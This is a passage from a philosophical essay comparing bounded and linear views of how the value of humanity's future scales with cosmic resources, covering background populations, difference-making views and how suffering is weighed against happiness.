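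Counting lives gives a rough sense of how wide the range is. About 10^11 people have lived so far. Common-sense utopia would contain about 10^18 lives over a billion years, and with one such society around every accessible star, the total would be 10^40. Suppose all these lives are equally good and the ceiling covers past lives as well as future ones. Then n lives reach a fraction n/(n + k) of the ceiling, where k is now also a number of lives.

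Suppose "close" means at least 90% of the ceiling, and that the world is not already close if past lives have contributed less than 10% of it. The half-way point must then be below about 10^17 lives for Common-sense utopia to come close, and above about 10^12 for past lives to have contributed so little, which is a range of five powers of ten.

Whether this window is narrow depends on how likely the different half-way points are. They range from 10^11 to 10^40 lives, which is 29 powers of ten. The window has about a one in six chance of containing the right answer if each power of ten is equally likely, but practically none if each number of lives is equally likely. There is little reason to make either assumption.

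The window is also much wider for a civilisation that fills the Milky Way than for one confined to a single solar system. With a Common-sense utopia around every star, the Milky Way civilisation would contain 5 × 10^29 lives, and its value would come close to the ceiling for any half-way point up to about 5 × 10^28. Nearly 17 of the 29 powers of ten would then fall within the window.

### What could justify a particular half-way point?

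In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), Mogensen asked why it should matter that value levels off, if the ceiling is high enough to allow futures many orders of magnitude better than the present. MacAskill agreed in principle, but he thought that people believe in a ceiling because of common-sense intuitions, which suggest one that is very low by cosmic standards. In his view, they imply that a utopia within the solar system would be more than halfway to the ceiling.

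This makes it hard to defend a half-way point in the middle of the range. MacAskill observes that the higher the ceiling, the closer the view is to linear, and the less it fits people's intuitions about Common-sense utopia. Someone who put the half-way point at a thousand galaxies would have to say that a utopia in one solar system is nearly worthless by comparison, which is the conclusion the ceiling was supposed to avoid.

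Intuitions about gambles can at least be turned into numbers. Take the choice between a guaranteed Common-sense utopia and a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size, with extinction otherwise. On the bounded function, with R at 1 for the smaller utopia, the guarantee is at least as good when

1/(1 + k) ≥ 0.1 × 20/(20 + k)

This is true when k is 18 or less. So anyone who refuses the gamble, and whose values follow this function, must put the half-way point at no more than 18 times the resources Common-sense utopia uses. Someone who refuses a 0.1% chance of an ideal cosmos can put it as high as about 1,000 times. Someone who accepts MacAskill's judgement that the utopia is already more than half way to the ceiling must put it at less than the utopia itself uses (k below 1).

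The intuition behind the limit of 18 isn't specific to solar systems. Many people would presumably also refuse to risk a happy town for a 10% chance of a happy region twenty times as large, if losing meant that everybody disappeared. The same calculation would then put the half-way point at no more than 18 towns, which humanity passed long ago. They might also refuse to risk a happy galaxy for the same chance of twenty, which would put the half-way point at no more than 18 galaxies. If people refuse the gamble at every size, they are reacting to the odds and the ratio, so their refusal cannot reveal a fixed point at which value levels off.

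A power function explains such a pattern better. If value is R^0.75, a utopia twenty times the size of another is about 9.5 times as good, so a 10% chance of the larger one is slightly worse than a guarantee of the smaller one, whatever the smaller one's size. But on that view, the Milky Way civilisation is worth about 2 × 10^-8, and Common-sense utopia about 3 × 10^-17. So people can refuse the modest gamble at every scale and still have to accept that both futures have near-zero value.

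The case for a low ceiling therefore rests mainly on gambles in which the prize is the whole cosmos, where intuitions are least trustworthy. On the logarithmic view, Common-sense utopia is better than a 0.1% chance of an ideal cosmos, which agrees with common sense, yet the utopia has only 1.4% of the possible value. Refusing the gamble shows that the utopia has at least 0.1% of the possible value, but not that it has 50%.

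Tyler John, another participant in the symposium, had a simpler worry. He wrote that someone could think 10^12 people would be great and more would be no better, but that this would be "a really weird thing to have written in the stars". He asked MacAskill for a view that "threads the needle" without being too crazy. MacAskill had already said he had no positive view he was excited about.

In the same discussion, David Manheim suggested that a lack of variety might limit the value of further lives. The half-way point would then depend on how many worthwhile kinds of life there are, so it would not be arbitrary in the way a bare number of people is.

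But the number of kinds would have to fall within a limited range, and it doubles with each further yes-or-no difference between lives. If value is proportional to the expected number of kinds that people have lived, then meeting the same standards (at most 10% for past lives and at least 90% for Common-sense utopia) requires between 40 and 58 such differences. With 39, past lives would already have covered about 17% of the kinds. With 59, Common-sense utopia would cover only 82%, and with 100, less than a millionth of a millionth. Anyone defending a theory of variety would therefore need to identify which differences between lives matter and count them fairly exactly.

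### A small linear part

Many people don't hold a purely linear or a purely bounded view. They might think that some goods, such as variety or the survival of human culture, level off early, while each additional happy life is always worth something. Bostrom claimed that such mixed views lead to a similar conclusion about cosmic resources if the part that does not level off is significant. A simple function shows how large that part has to be:

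V(R) = S(R) + cR

Here S(R) is the value of the goods that level off, and c is the value each star system adds through the goods that do not. Let c be 0.01, and let S(R) be R/(R + 1), which has a ceiling of 1 and reaches half of that at one star system.

In Common-sense utopia, the goods that level off contribute 0.5 and the linear part contributes 0.01, about 2% of the total, which someone living there could easily overlook. But the two parts are equal at about 100 star systems, and at 10^22 star systems the linear part is worth 10^20 while the other part is still worth 1. Common-sense utopia therefore has about 5 × 10^-21 of the value of full use, and the Milky Way civilisation again has 5 × 10^-11.

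Making c much smaller doesn't change this for a long time.

| Value of c per star system | Common-sense utopia | Milky Way civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 × 10^-21 | 5 × 10^-11 |
| 10^-10 | 5 × 10^-13 | 5 × 10^-11 |
| 10^-20 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 10^-22 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | Nearly 1 |

Bostrom's claim holds up well when the parts are measured this way. The linear part can be insignificant by everyday standards, as long as it is worth much more than 10^-22 per star system on a scale where all the other goods together can be worth at most 1. No choice that people make within one solar system could reveal whether c is 10^-10 or zero, because the difference it makes there is one part in five billion. Yet the Milky Way civilisation scores near zero if c is 10^-10 and near the maximum if c is zero.

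This example assumes that the two kinds of good add together, but a critic might think they depend on each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value could be a product of several factors, so that a low score on one makes the total low. Multiplying would not help the small futures in this example. If V(R) is S(R) × cR, value still grows in proportion to R once S is near its ceiling, and Common-sense utopia is worth 5 × 10^-23, which is less than on a purely linear view.

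What does rescue them is a different way of giving the linear part a small weight. Instead of fixing the value that each star system adds, someone could fix how much each part contributes when a civilisation uses everything. If the goods that level off get 99% of the weight and the linear part gets 1%, the function is

V(R) = 0.99 × S(R) + 0.01 × R/10^22

Common-sense utopia is now worth about 0.5 and the Milky Way civilisation about 0.99. Even with equal weights, they would be worth 0.25 and 0.5. So two people could both say they give the linear part a weight of about 1%, yet one would think Common-sense utopia achieves half of what is possible and the other would think it achieves almost nothing. In the earlier function, c is about 10^-24 for the first person and 10^-2 for the second.

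Weighting the parts by their greatest attainable values makes the importance of each star system depend, oddly, on how many others we can reach. Suppose engineers find that no spacecraft can exceed a tenth of light speed, which reduces the accessible star systems from 10^22 to 10^19. The linear part must still contribute 1% at full use, so each star system must contribute a thousand times as much. A happy society around one distant star would then become a thousand times more important relative to variety or human culture. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar objection to one method of comparing rival moral views, and it seems just as strong when the competing values belong to one person.

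Fixing c directly avoids this problem, but people with mixed values must then choose between a tiny c and an extreme gamble. With the function above, anyone who won't trade a guaranteed Common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of an ideal cosmos must set c no higher than about 5 × 10^-20. Someone who thinks that happy lives around another star add even a billionth as much value as the goods that level off has to accept the gamble, with its 99.9% risk of extinction.

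## Whether levelling off still matters if the universe has many other inhabitants

If value reaches half its ceiling at one star system, the Milky Way civilisation is worth nearly 1, but only if nobody else lives in the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the ceiling most naturally applies to the value of the whole universe. Past people, animals and distant civilisations then bring the universe's value closer to the ceiling before humanity's future adds anything. They make up the background population, everyone whose existence and welfare our choices do not affect. If this population is large enough, a view on which value levels off early can give almost the same results as a linear one.

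### A short stretch of the curve

Any smooth curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that humanity can only move along such a stretch. The universe is so big, they say, that it very probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, so anything humanity does changes the total by only a tiny proportion.

The bounded function g(x) = x/(x + k) shows how this works. Let B be the number of star systems that others put to the best use whatever we do, R the number that a civilisation from Earth uses, and M the most it could use, which is 10^22. The civilisation raises the value of the universe from g(B) to g(B + R), so it adds

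g(B + R) − g(B) = kR / ((B + k)(B + R + k))

Dividing this by what the civilisation would add if it used all M star systems gives its value on the scale from 0 to 1:

(R/M) × (B + M + k)/(B + R + k)

The first part is the civilisation's share of the accessible resources. The second part is the boost a small civilisation gets because value levels off. This boost shrinks towards 1 as B grows.

An empty universe would give the same result if the half-way point were B + k instead of k. Each star system that others use well therefore raises the effective half-way point by one star system. In the table, k is 1.

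| Star systems others use well (B) | Common-sense utopia | Milky Way civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Nearly 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | Nearly 1 |
| 5 × 10^11 (one galaxy) | 2 × 10^-12 | 0.5 |
| 10^20 (a hundredth of M) | 10^-20 | 5 × 10^-9 |
| 10^24 (a hundred times M) | 10^-22 | 5 × 10^-11 |

Even a background far smaller than the accessible universe can have a large effect. If others make good use of more than about one galaxy, the Milky Way civilisation is worth less than half.

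A low ceiling was attractive mainly because it justified refusing some gambles with extinction, and a background this large removes that justification. If k is 1 and 18 other Common-sense utopias exist anywhere in space or time, a guaranteed Common-sense utopia is worse than a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times its size.

### What Tarsney and Thomas proved

Tarsney and Thomas (2024) proved a related result for several well-known moral views in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. They call a view additive if the value of a world is a sum to which each individual contributes independently. The total view is additive and average utilitarianism is not. When the background population is large enough, many non-additive views rank options in the same way as some additive view, and their measures of how much better one option is than another become arbitrarily close to that view's.

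The simplest case is average utilitarianism. Suppose that B people with an average wellbeing of a already exist, and we add n people who each have a wellbeing of w. The average changes by

(B × a + n × w)/(B + n) − a = n(w − a)/(B + n)

If the background population B is small, the change soon approaches its limit of w − a as the number of new people n grows, and adding more people then makes little difference. If B is much larger than n, the change is close to n(w − a)/B, so twice as many new people have almost twice the effect. The change reaches half its limit when n equals B.

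The new people raise the average only if they are better off than the background population. With a large background, average utilitarianism therefore gives the same results as critical-level utilitarianism, an additive view on which each life adds its wellbeing minus a fixed amount, in this case the background average. Tarsney and Thomas found similar additive counterparts for other views.

| Non-additive view | Additive counterpart with a large background |
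|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | Critical-level utilitarianism |
| Hurka's and Ng's compromises, which multiply average wellbeing by a function of population size that has a ceiling | Critical-level utilitarianism |
| Total or average wellbeing, minus a penalty for inequality | Prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off |
| Rank discounting with a floor, where happier people get less weight but never less than a fixed minimum | The total view |

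One view that Tarsney and Thomas examined has no additive counterpart. It reverses Sider's formula, giving the most weight to the worst-off person and less and less to each happier one, with no minimum weight. If the background population is large, adding one person whose life is slightly worse than the best existing lives can make the world so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and think it is crazy.

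A view can become additive without favouring expansion. If distant civilisations are happier than our descendants would be, each new person lowers the average, so an average utilitarian should want a small future population or none. If the average is below zero, as it may be for wild animals, adding mildly unhappy people counts as an improvement. Tarsney and Thomas think the average is probably close to zero if small animals make up most of the background population, but could be almost anything if advanced civilisations do.

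People whose choices depend on the background can also be manipulated. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in the first version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in Andromeda, who can communicate but not travel. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives and send us proof. This would bring the background's average welfare close to zero, and the average utilitarians here would start to choose as total utilitarians do. The average utilitarians could not do the same to the Andromedans, because what exists in the Milky Way makes no difference to what a total utilitarian should do in Andromeda.

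### How many others are there?

Tarsney and Thomas count wild animals as well as the 10^11 humans who have lived so far, using deliberately low estimates for the animals. They assume that 10^11 wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20.

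Distant civilisations could be far more numerous, but the evidence for them is much weaker. The observable universe contains about 400 billion galaxies, 20 times as many as the accessible part. Measurements have not detected any curvature of space on the largest scales, so the whole universe is probably at least 7.7 times the size of the observable part, or 154 times the size of the accessible part. Its size has no known upper limit. If civilisations arise independently in many places, at least 99% of them should therefore be out of reach. Tarsney and Thomas call such civilisations entirely speculative and are much less confident about them than about past animals.

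The next table applies the formula for average utilitarianism. As before, Common-sense utopia has 10^18 lives, and full use of the accessible resources gives 10^40. The table assumes that all these lives are equally good and better than the background average, and that nobody can raise the average further by concentrating resources on a few extraordinarily happy individuals.

| Background population | Common-sense utopia | Milky Way civilisation |
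|---|---|---|
| Past humans (10^11) | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |
| Past mammals (6.6 × 10^17) | 0.6 | Nearly 1 |
| Past vertebrates (5 × 10^20) | 0.002 | Nearly 1 |
| A hundredth of what the accessible universe could support (10^38) | 10^-20 | 5 × 10^-9 |
| A hundred times what it could support (10^42) | 10^-22 | 5 × 10^-11 |

Past animals can make Common-sense utopia look small to an average utilitarian, but only large civilisations elsewhere could do the same to the Milky Way civilisation. Even counting all the vertebrates in Earth's history would hardly change how large it looks.

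Some people would count animals for less than humans. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests that a mouse should count as a fiftieth of a person. Applying that weight to all past mammals would reduce their effective number to about 10^16, and Common-sense utopia would be worth 0.99 instead of 0.6. Weighting them by lifespan and by the number of neurons in a mouse's cortex would reduce it to about 10^13. Tarsney and Thomas object that such weights conflict with equal consideration for everyone. They also point out that 10^13 is still a thousand times the present human population. That is a good reply if the choice affects only people alive now, but not if the alternative to a small utopia is a vast one.

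Past animals matter even less if the ceiling applies to total wellbeing. Under average utilitarianism, each animal counts as one member of the population however little happiness it had, but a ceiling on total wellbeing depends only on the amount of happiness, so animals whose lives were close to neutral add very little. Past humans also add little, because 10^11 lives are only a ten-millionth of the number in Common-sense utopia. Earth's history then barely changes the value of either future, and the argument for linearity depends entirely on life elsewhere.

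### Extinction and confinement

A smaller background population is enough to make human extinction extremely important to an average utilitarian. Tarsney and Thomas compare two improvements, assuming that the background population has an average wellbeing of zero. The first prevents a catastrophe and so adds 10^17 future people with a wellbeing of 2. The second raises the wellbeing of the 10^10 people alive now from 1 to 1.5.

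| Background population | Value of adding the future people, as a multiple of helping the present ones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 10^13 | 4,000 |
| 10^20 | 40 million |

The figure is also 40 million on the additive counterpart. With no background population, the present generation is the whole population, so helping it changes the average a lot. Adding even 10^13 others makes that effect a thousand times smaller.

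In the middle row, extinction matters enormously but the size of the future does not. Doubling the future population would leave the figure at about 4,000, because 10^17 people already outnumber the background by 10,000 to one. Value is roughly proportional to the size of the future only if the background is larger than the future population, as in the last row.

Tarsney and Thomas use "existential catastrophe" for any event in the near future that drastically reduces the number of future people, which can include permanent confinement to Earth as well as extinction. If the background population is larger than the present generation but smaller than the future population, average utilitarians should consider extinction far worse than confinement, since it would lose nearly all of the future's value, while confinement might lose almost none.

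### When a short stretch is still curved

A large background population is not enough to make bounded views linear in practice. A curve is nearly straight only over a stretch that is short compared with the distance over which its slope changes, and on some curves that distance does not grow as the total rises.

The bounded function 1 − 2^(−x/k) is an example. If others already use B star systems, a civilisation that uses R more adds

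2^(−B/k) × (1 − 2^(−R/k))

The first part is the same for every R, so it cancels out when we compare futures. With k at 1, Common-sense utopia is worth 0.5 and the Milky Way civilisation nearly 1, however many other civilisations exist. The hyperbolic tangent from *Beyond Existential Risk* behaves almost the same way once the background is large. The functions 1 − 2^(−x/k) and x/(x + k) give similar results in an otherwise empty universe but can differ by a factor of 20 billion in a crowded one.

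If value follows the exponential function, the existence of other civilisations makes everything humanity does much less important. If there were a hundred other utopias, one more would add about 10^-30 of what the first added. This does not change how possible human futures compare with one another, but it would matter when weighing those futures against something the ceiling does not cover, such as keeping a promise.

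Uncertainty about the background is a bigger problem for the argument, because it affects x/(x + k) too. Suppose there is a 99% chance that others use 10^24 star systems well and a 1% chance that they use none. If k is 1, using all the accessible resources adds nearly 1 to the value of an empty universe but only about 10^-26 to the value of the crowded one. Almost all the expected value therefore comes from the empty universe, where using one galaxy is nearly as good as using 20 billion. So the Milky Way civilisation has nearly the same expected value as one that uses all the accessible resources. For it to have less than half that value, the chance of an empty universe would have to be below about 10^-26, and nobody can be that sure that others exist.

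Average utilitarianism is less sensitive. If there is a 1% chance that past vertebrates are the only background and a 99% chance that the background is 10^42, the Milky Way civilisation is worth about 0.5. If the chance that past vertebrates are the only background is 0.1%, it is worth about 0.09. Tarsney and Thomas set risk aside when they assess the importance of existential catastrophe, and doubt that people with non-additive views should simply maximise expected value.

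Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion that a ceiling on the value of the universe makes no practical difference therefore holds only if we are nearly certain that distant civilisations exist, if value levels off along a suitable curve, or if we handle risk in some other way. Rejecting the conclusion is uncomfortable too, because someone with a low ceiling would then plan the whole future around the possibility that humanity is alone, even if they thought it very unlikely, much as Beckstead and Thomas's utopians bet on a conspiracy about their past.

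### If the universe is infinite

The universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many civilisations. If their combined wellbeing is infinite, value has already reached its ceiling, and every future open to humanity adds exactly zero. We then cannot measure how good the Milky Way civilisation is by dividing the value it adds by the value another future adds, because zero divided by zero is undefined.

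One solution is to take the limit as a finite background grows. With x/(x + k), the result approaches R/M, the linear answer. With 1 − 2^(−x/k), the result doesn't change as the background grows, so whether levelling off matters still depends on the choice of curve.

Tarsney and Thomas similarly suggest that if we can affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, each non-additive view they cover should agree exactly with its additive counterpart, because the background population is as large as it could be. The main difficulty is defining the average wellbeing of an infinite population. One proposal is to take the average within a region of space and time and let the region expand without limit, but the average might not settle down to the same number from every starting point.

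Linear views must be modified too if the universe is infinite, because adding a galaxy of happy people to an infinite total leaves the total infinite. One way is to compare two outcomes by adding up the differences between them, person by person, rather than comparing their totals. An infinite universe does not by itself favour either linear views or views on which value levels off.

### Counting only what humanity adds

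A difference-making view avoids most of these problems because its ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes. The value of using R star systems is g(R) whatever exists elsewhere, so even in an infinite universe, both futures keep the values they would have in an otherwise empty one. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor, and on these views only what we do inside the bubble matters, however many other bubbles there are.

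Difference-making views fit the intuitions that make people want a ceiling on value. People who refuse to risk Common-sense utopia for a small chance of something larger do so without first considering how many aliens there are. Difference-making views also avoid the ancient-Egypt objection.

It is less clear why the ceiling should apply to humanity as a whole. If each settled galaxy eventually became a separate civilisation with its own ceiling, 20 billion galaxies would be worth 20 billion times as much as one, and value would again be proportional to resources. Applying the ceiling to each generation separately would have a similar effect over time.

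Tarsney and Thomas discuss a related proposal to consider only beings in our causal future (the part of space and time that our actions could still affect). Their first objection also applies to difference-making views. If an act would make the world better, that is a simple and compelling reason to do it. It is much harder to explain why we should improve our own part of the world if that makes the whole worse.

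Their second objection is that people who share this outlook can work against each other. Suppose two planners both want the highest average wellbeing in their own causal future:

1. The first planner creates either one person with a wellbeing of 0, who will die before the second planner acts, or one person with a wellbeing of −1, who will live later.
2. The second planner then creates either three people with a wellbeing of 5 or one person with a wellbeing of 6.

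If the first planner creates the earlier person, the second ignores that person and creates the single happy one, since an average of 6 is better than 5. The first planner, who counts everybody, gets an average of 3. If the first planner instead creates the unhappy later person, the second must count that person and does better by creating the three happy people, for an average of 3.5. So the first planner deliberately creates someone with a bad life. Both planners would have preferred the earlier person followed by the three happy ones, which the first would rate at 3.75 and the second at 5.

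Moorhouse and MacAskill's main objection to difference-making views with a ceiling is that they violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Suppose a distant galaxy is equally likely to contain zero or ten flourishing star systems. Project A creates ten flourishing star systems here in either case. Project B creates 21 if the distant galaxy is empty and none if it contains ten.

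| Total flourishing star systems | Distant galaxy empty | Distant galaxy has ten |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 20 |
| Project B | 21 | 10 |

Both projects guarantee a total of at least 10, with an even chance of 20 under project A and of 21 under project B. B is therefore better for the universe, since it is at least as likely as A to reach any given total and more likely to reach 21. But on a difference-making view with k = 1, A is worth 10/11 (about 0.91) and B is worth half of 21/22 (about 0.48), so A is much better.

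Defenders could reply that A reliably achieves something, while B's good result depends partly on luck elsewhere. This reply makes sense if the aim is for humanity to have achievements of its own, but less sense if the aim is for beings to have good lives, because it doesn't matter to them who made their lives possible.

This example depends on the ceiling. Without one, a difference-making view would choose B, because its expected 10.5 star systems exceed the other option's ten. In *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2024), Hilary Greaves, Thomas, Mogensen and MacAskill show that caring about the difference one makes leads to such violations when combined with risk aversion. A ceiling makes people risk-averse in the same way.

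They also show that such preferences can be collectively self-defeating. Suppose a million civilisations each choose between a guaranteed Common-sense utopia and a 10% chance of one twenty times as large, with extinction otherwise. If all of them refuse the gamble, there are a million utopias. If all of them accept and their luck is independent, about 100,000 succeed, and together they contain as many happy people as two million of the smaller utopias. If each civilisation considers only the difference it makes, they all refuse, and the universe ends up with half as many happy people as if they had all accepted.

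### Galaxies that others would use

The linear estimate for the Milky Way civilisation, one part in 20 billion, assumes that nobody else would put the remaining galaxies to extremely good use. If other civilisations would settle the galaxies we leave empty, staying in the Milky Way wastes less.

Suppose that if we left a galaxy alone, others would use it to produce a fraction u of the value we would. On a linear view, each galaxy we use adds only 1 − u times the value we produce with it. If u is the same for every galaxy, including our own, using all the galaxies still adds 20 billion times as much as the Milky Way civilisation does, so the ratio of the small future to the large one is still 5 × 10^-11. Other civilisations reduce what is at stake for humanity by the same factor in both futures.

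The result changes if others would take the distant galaxies but never reach ours. The Milky Way then adds its full value and each of the others adds 1 − u, so the Milky Way civilisation is worth about

1 / (1 + (1 − u) × 2 × 10^10)

If others would use those galaxies 99% as well as we would, this figure is 5 × 10^-9. It reaches a half only if they would match us to within about one part in 20 billion. But if they would do better than us, settling those galaxies would do harm, and in the best feasible future humanity would leave them alone.

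Even if the universe has many other civilisations, they may be too far away to use the galaxies humanity could reach. Suppose one spacefaring civilisation arises for every thousand regions as big as the accessible universe, and the whole universe contains a million such regions, so that there are about a thousand civilisations. A rival could compete with us for galaxies if it started up to twice as far away as the most distant galaxy we can reach. The volume within that distance is eight times that of the accessible universe, so the chance that it contains even one rival would be below 1%. The other civilisations could then make a bounded view nearly linear without ever using a galaxy that humanity could have reached.

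## How suffering and other bads change the result

Small futures score well on a bounded view with a low ceiling, but every figure so far for such views rests on the assumption that the future contains nothing bad. Any real civilisation will probably contain some suffering or injustice. How much this lowers the value of the future depends on how the view combines good with bad, and on whether it also limits how bad a future can be.

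### Two ways to combine goods and bads

Let G be the number of star systems that a civilisation puts to the best possible use, and B the number it puts to uses as bad as the best use is good. The figures below use the bounded function g(x) = x/(x + 1), which reaches half its upper bound at one star system. For now, bads follow the same curve with a minus sign, so g(−x) = −g(x). Only humanity's own goods and bads count, as on a difference-making view.

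Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two methods:

- Separate aggregation applies the function to the goods and to the bads, then subtracts one result from the other: V = g(G) − g(B).
- Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods first, then applies the function to what is left: V = g(G − B).

Separate and joint aggregation can rank two futures differently. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, humanity can produce either ten units of good and one of bad, or five units of good and no bad. With the function above, the first future is worth 0.41 under separate aggregation and 0.9 under joint aggregation. The second is worth 0.83 under both, so it is the better future under separate aggregation but the worse one under joint aggregation.

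### One bad star system in 10^22

Suppose a civilisation uses all 10^22 accessible star systems perfectly, except for one that is full of suffering. On joint aggregation, the bad system cancels out one good one, and the future is still worth almost exactly 1. On separate aggregation, the goods are worth nearly 1 and the bads −0.5, so the future is worth only 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the proportion of bads to about four millionths of a cent out of the world's wealth of about $400 trillion.

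This case is meant to show that a low ceiling does not make a near-best future easy to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future near-best if its value is at least 0.9. On separate aggregation, once the goods have reached the ceiling, a future's value is 1/(B + 1), where B is the amount of bads, measured in star systems' worth. A near-best future can therefore contain at most a ninth of a star system's worth of bads in the accessible universe. If one group ran one galaxy as cruelly as possible, an otherwise perfect future would be worth 2 × 10^-12.

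Growth can then make the future worse. The next table assumes that 1% of resources go to bads, whatever the size of the civilisation.

| Star systems in use | Value on separate aggregation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 5 × 10^11 (the Milky Way) | 2 × 10^-10 |
| 10^22 (all accessible systems) | 10^-20 |

The best size for a civilisation is about ten star systems. Beyond that, the value of the goods can increase very little, while the disvalue of the bads is still growing towards its limit. A larger civilisation might be better at preventing suffering, but one that filled the Milky Way would have to keep its bads below about one star system in 500 billion to be worth at least 0.5.

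A higher half-way point would make separate aggregation more forgiving, but Common-sense utopia would then be near zero again.

### Pain within happy lives

Separate aggregation also requires deciding what counts as one bad thing. When MacAskill and finm (Moorhouse's username) summarised the argument for an online forum in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a commenter called OscarD replied that it is hard to say whether the units should be moments, whole lives or galaxies.

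The choice of unit can greatly change the result. Suppose that everyone in the Milky Way civilisation has a life that is 99% joy and 1% equally intense pain. The civilisation is worth 2 × 10^-10 if the units are moments, as in the table, but nearly 1 if the units are whole lives, because it then contains no bad lives.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses a theory on which the value of extra happy people has an upper limit within any period, while the badness of extra suffering has no limit. If every life contains some intense suffering, this theory implies that a large enough population with wonderful lives would be worse than ten billion people living about as well as people did when he wrote. Parfit called this the Ridiculous Conclusion. One way to avoid it is to say that suffering in an extra life makes the world worse only if that life is not worth living.

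That does not save the theory. Parfit imagines a population in which nearly everyone lives far better than people do now, but one person in every ten billion has an illness that makes life not worth living. If the population is large enough, the theory implies that it would be better if nobody existed. Suppose the Milky Way civilisation has the same rate of illness, and each ill person's life is as bad as a happy life is good. The bads then amount to 50 star systems' worth of lives. If they count in full, the civilisation is worth 1 − 50, or −49.

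Because the limit on happiness applies to each period separately, the theory also implies that the same people would make a very good future if they lived in different centuries. Parfit could not believe that timing alone made such a difference. A single limit for all of time would remove that problem but still give the Milky Way civilisation a value of −49.

### A balance that tips

Joint aggregation avoids giving so much weight to small amounts of bad, but it has another problem, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping. Suppose a million galaxies are full of good things, a million are full of equally bad things, and one extra star system contains a Common-sense utopia. The two million galaxies cancel out, leaving one good star system, so on joint aggregation this future is worth 0.5. Without the extra system, it would be worth 0, the same as extinction.

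Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a small change in the balance could turn a future no better than extinction into one with half of all possible value. Under separate aggregation, the extra system adds only 4 × 10^-36.

Joint aggregation looks worse in a more ordinary case, so it would not help a defender much to reply that goods and bads would almost never balance so exactly. If 51% of the accessible star systems were good and 49% were bad, the surplus would still be 2 × 10^20 systems. The future would then be worth nearly 1 and count as practically ideal, despite misery in almost half the systems.

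OscarD suggested a version of Ng's compromise, which multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. In this version, bad populations count in proportion to their size. One more happy system barely changes the value of a vast population, because it barely changes the average or the size. The table compares this version with the two methods above and with a linear view, on which the value is (G − B)/10^22.

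| Future | Separate | Joint | Average times size | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia, no bads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10^-22 |
| Whole cosmos, one bad system | 0.5 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |
| A million good galaxies, a million bad, one extra utopia | 4 × 10^-36 | 0.5 | 10^-18 | 10^-22 |
| Whole cosmos, 51% good and 49% bad | 8 × 10^-24 | Nearly 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The linear view gives reasonable results in the last three rows, because a small proportion of bads always does proportionally small damage. Its only strange result is for Common-sense utopia. OscarD's proposal gives reasonable results in every row, and MacAskill agreed that it avoids tipping. But the tipping returns when the average falls below zero. If the extra star system in the third row were bad instead of good, the future would be worth −1, which is as far below extinction as the best feasible future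 is above it.

### Is there a limit to badness?

The symmetric function sets a floor of −1 on the value of any future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a floor is implausible if the world could get close to it. Suppose the universe contains 1,000 star systems of suffering and nothing good. Its value is −0.999, so no amount of further suffering could lower it by more than about 0.001. On separate aggregation, slightly more than a thousandth of a star system's worth of happiness would justify creating any amount of extra suffering. On joint aggregation, it would be worth accepting a 50% chance of unlimited extra suffering for a 50% chance of just enough happiness to cancel out the existing suffering.

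*Beyond Existential Risk* uses an example called Common-sense Infernotopia to argue against a floor. In this example, all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this happen or use a new technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering begins or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times the size is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. With the symmetric function, it is worth using whenever that chance is below 55%.

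The paper finds the 10% answer at least fairly plausible. It argues that a wonderful society would not be anything like ten times better if it had ten times as many people, but that a hell does seem to become many times worse with ten times as many victims, and that a much larger hell could be twice as bad, however bad the smaller one is.

Parfit reached the same view by comparing two hells. In one, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years, and in the other, ten million suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. The second seems far worse, because it contains almost a million times as much suffering. Parfit thought it much harder to believe that extra suffering eventually stops mattering than to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

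Still, anyone who puts a ceiling on value to escape the St Petersburg paradox has the same reason to put a floor under it. If ever larger hells replaced the game's prizes, playing would be worse than any outcome it could produce. But the floor could be lower than the worst outcome that all the accessible resources could produce. It would then solve the paradox and fit the 10% answer, though badness would have no limit in practice.

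The argument against a floor also relies on a form of separability. Parfit says that an extra person's agony is equally bad however many others suffer, and supporters of the linear view say the same about the goodness of an extra person's happiness. Someone who accepts the first claim but rejects the second has to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a suffering being exists and is harmed, whereas nobody misses out if a happy being is never born. But that is a reason to care less about creating any happy people, including the first hundred billion, and it doesn't explain why their value should level off as their number grows.

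### When extinction looks better than survival

If good has a ceiling near one solar system's worth and bad has no floor within reach, the worst possible future is about 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. Suppose that survival leads to a hell across the whole accessible universe with probability p, and otherwise to the best feasible future. Survival is then better than extinction only if

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 10^22

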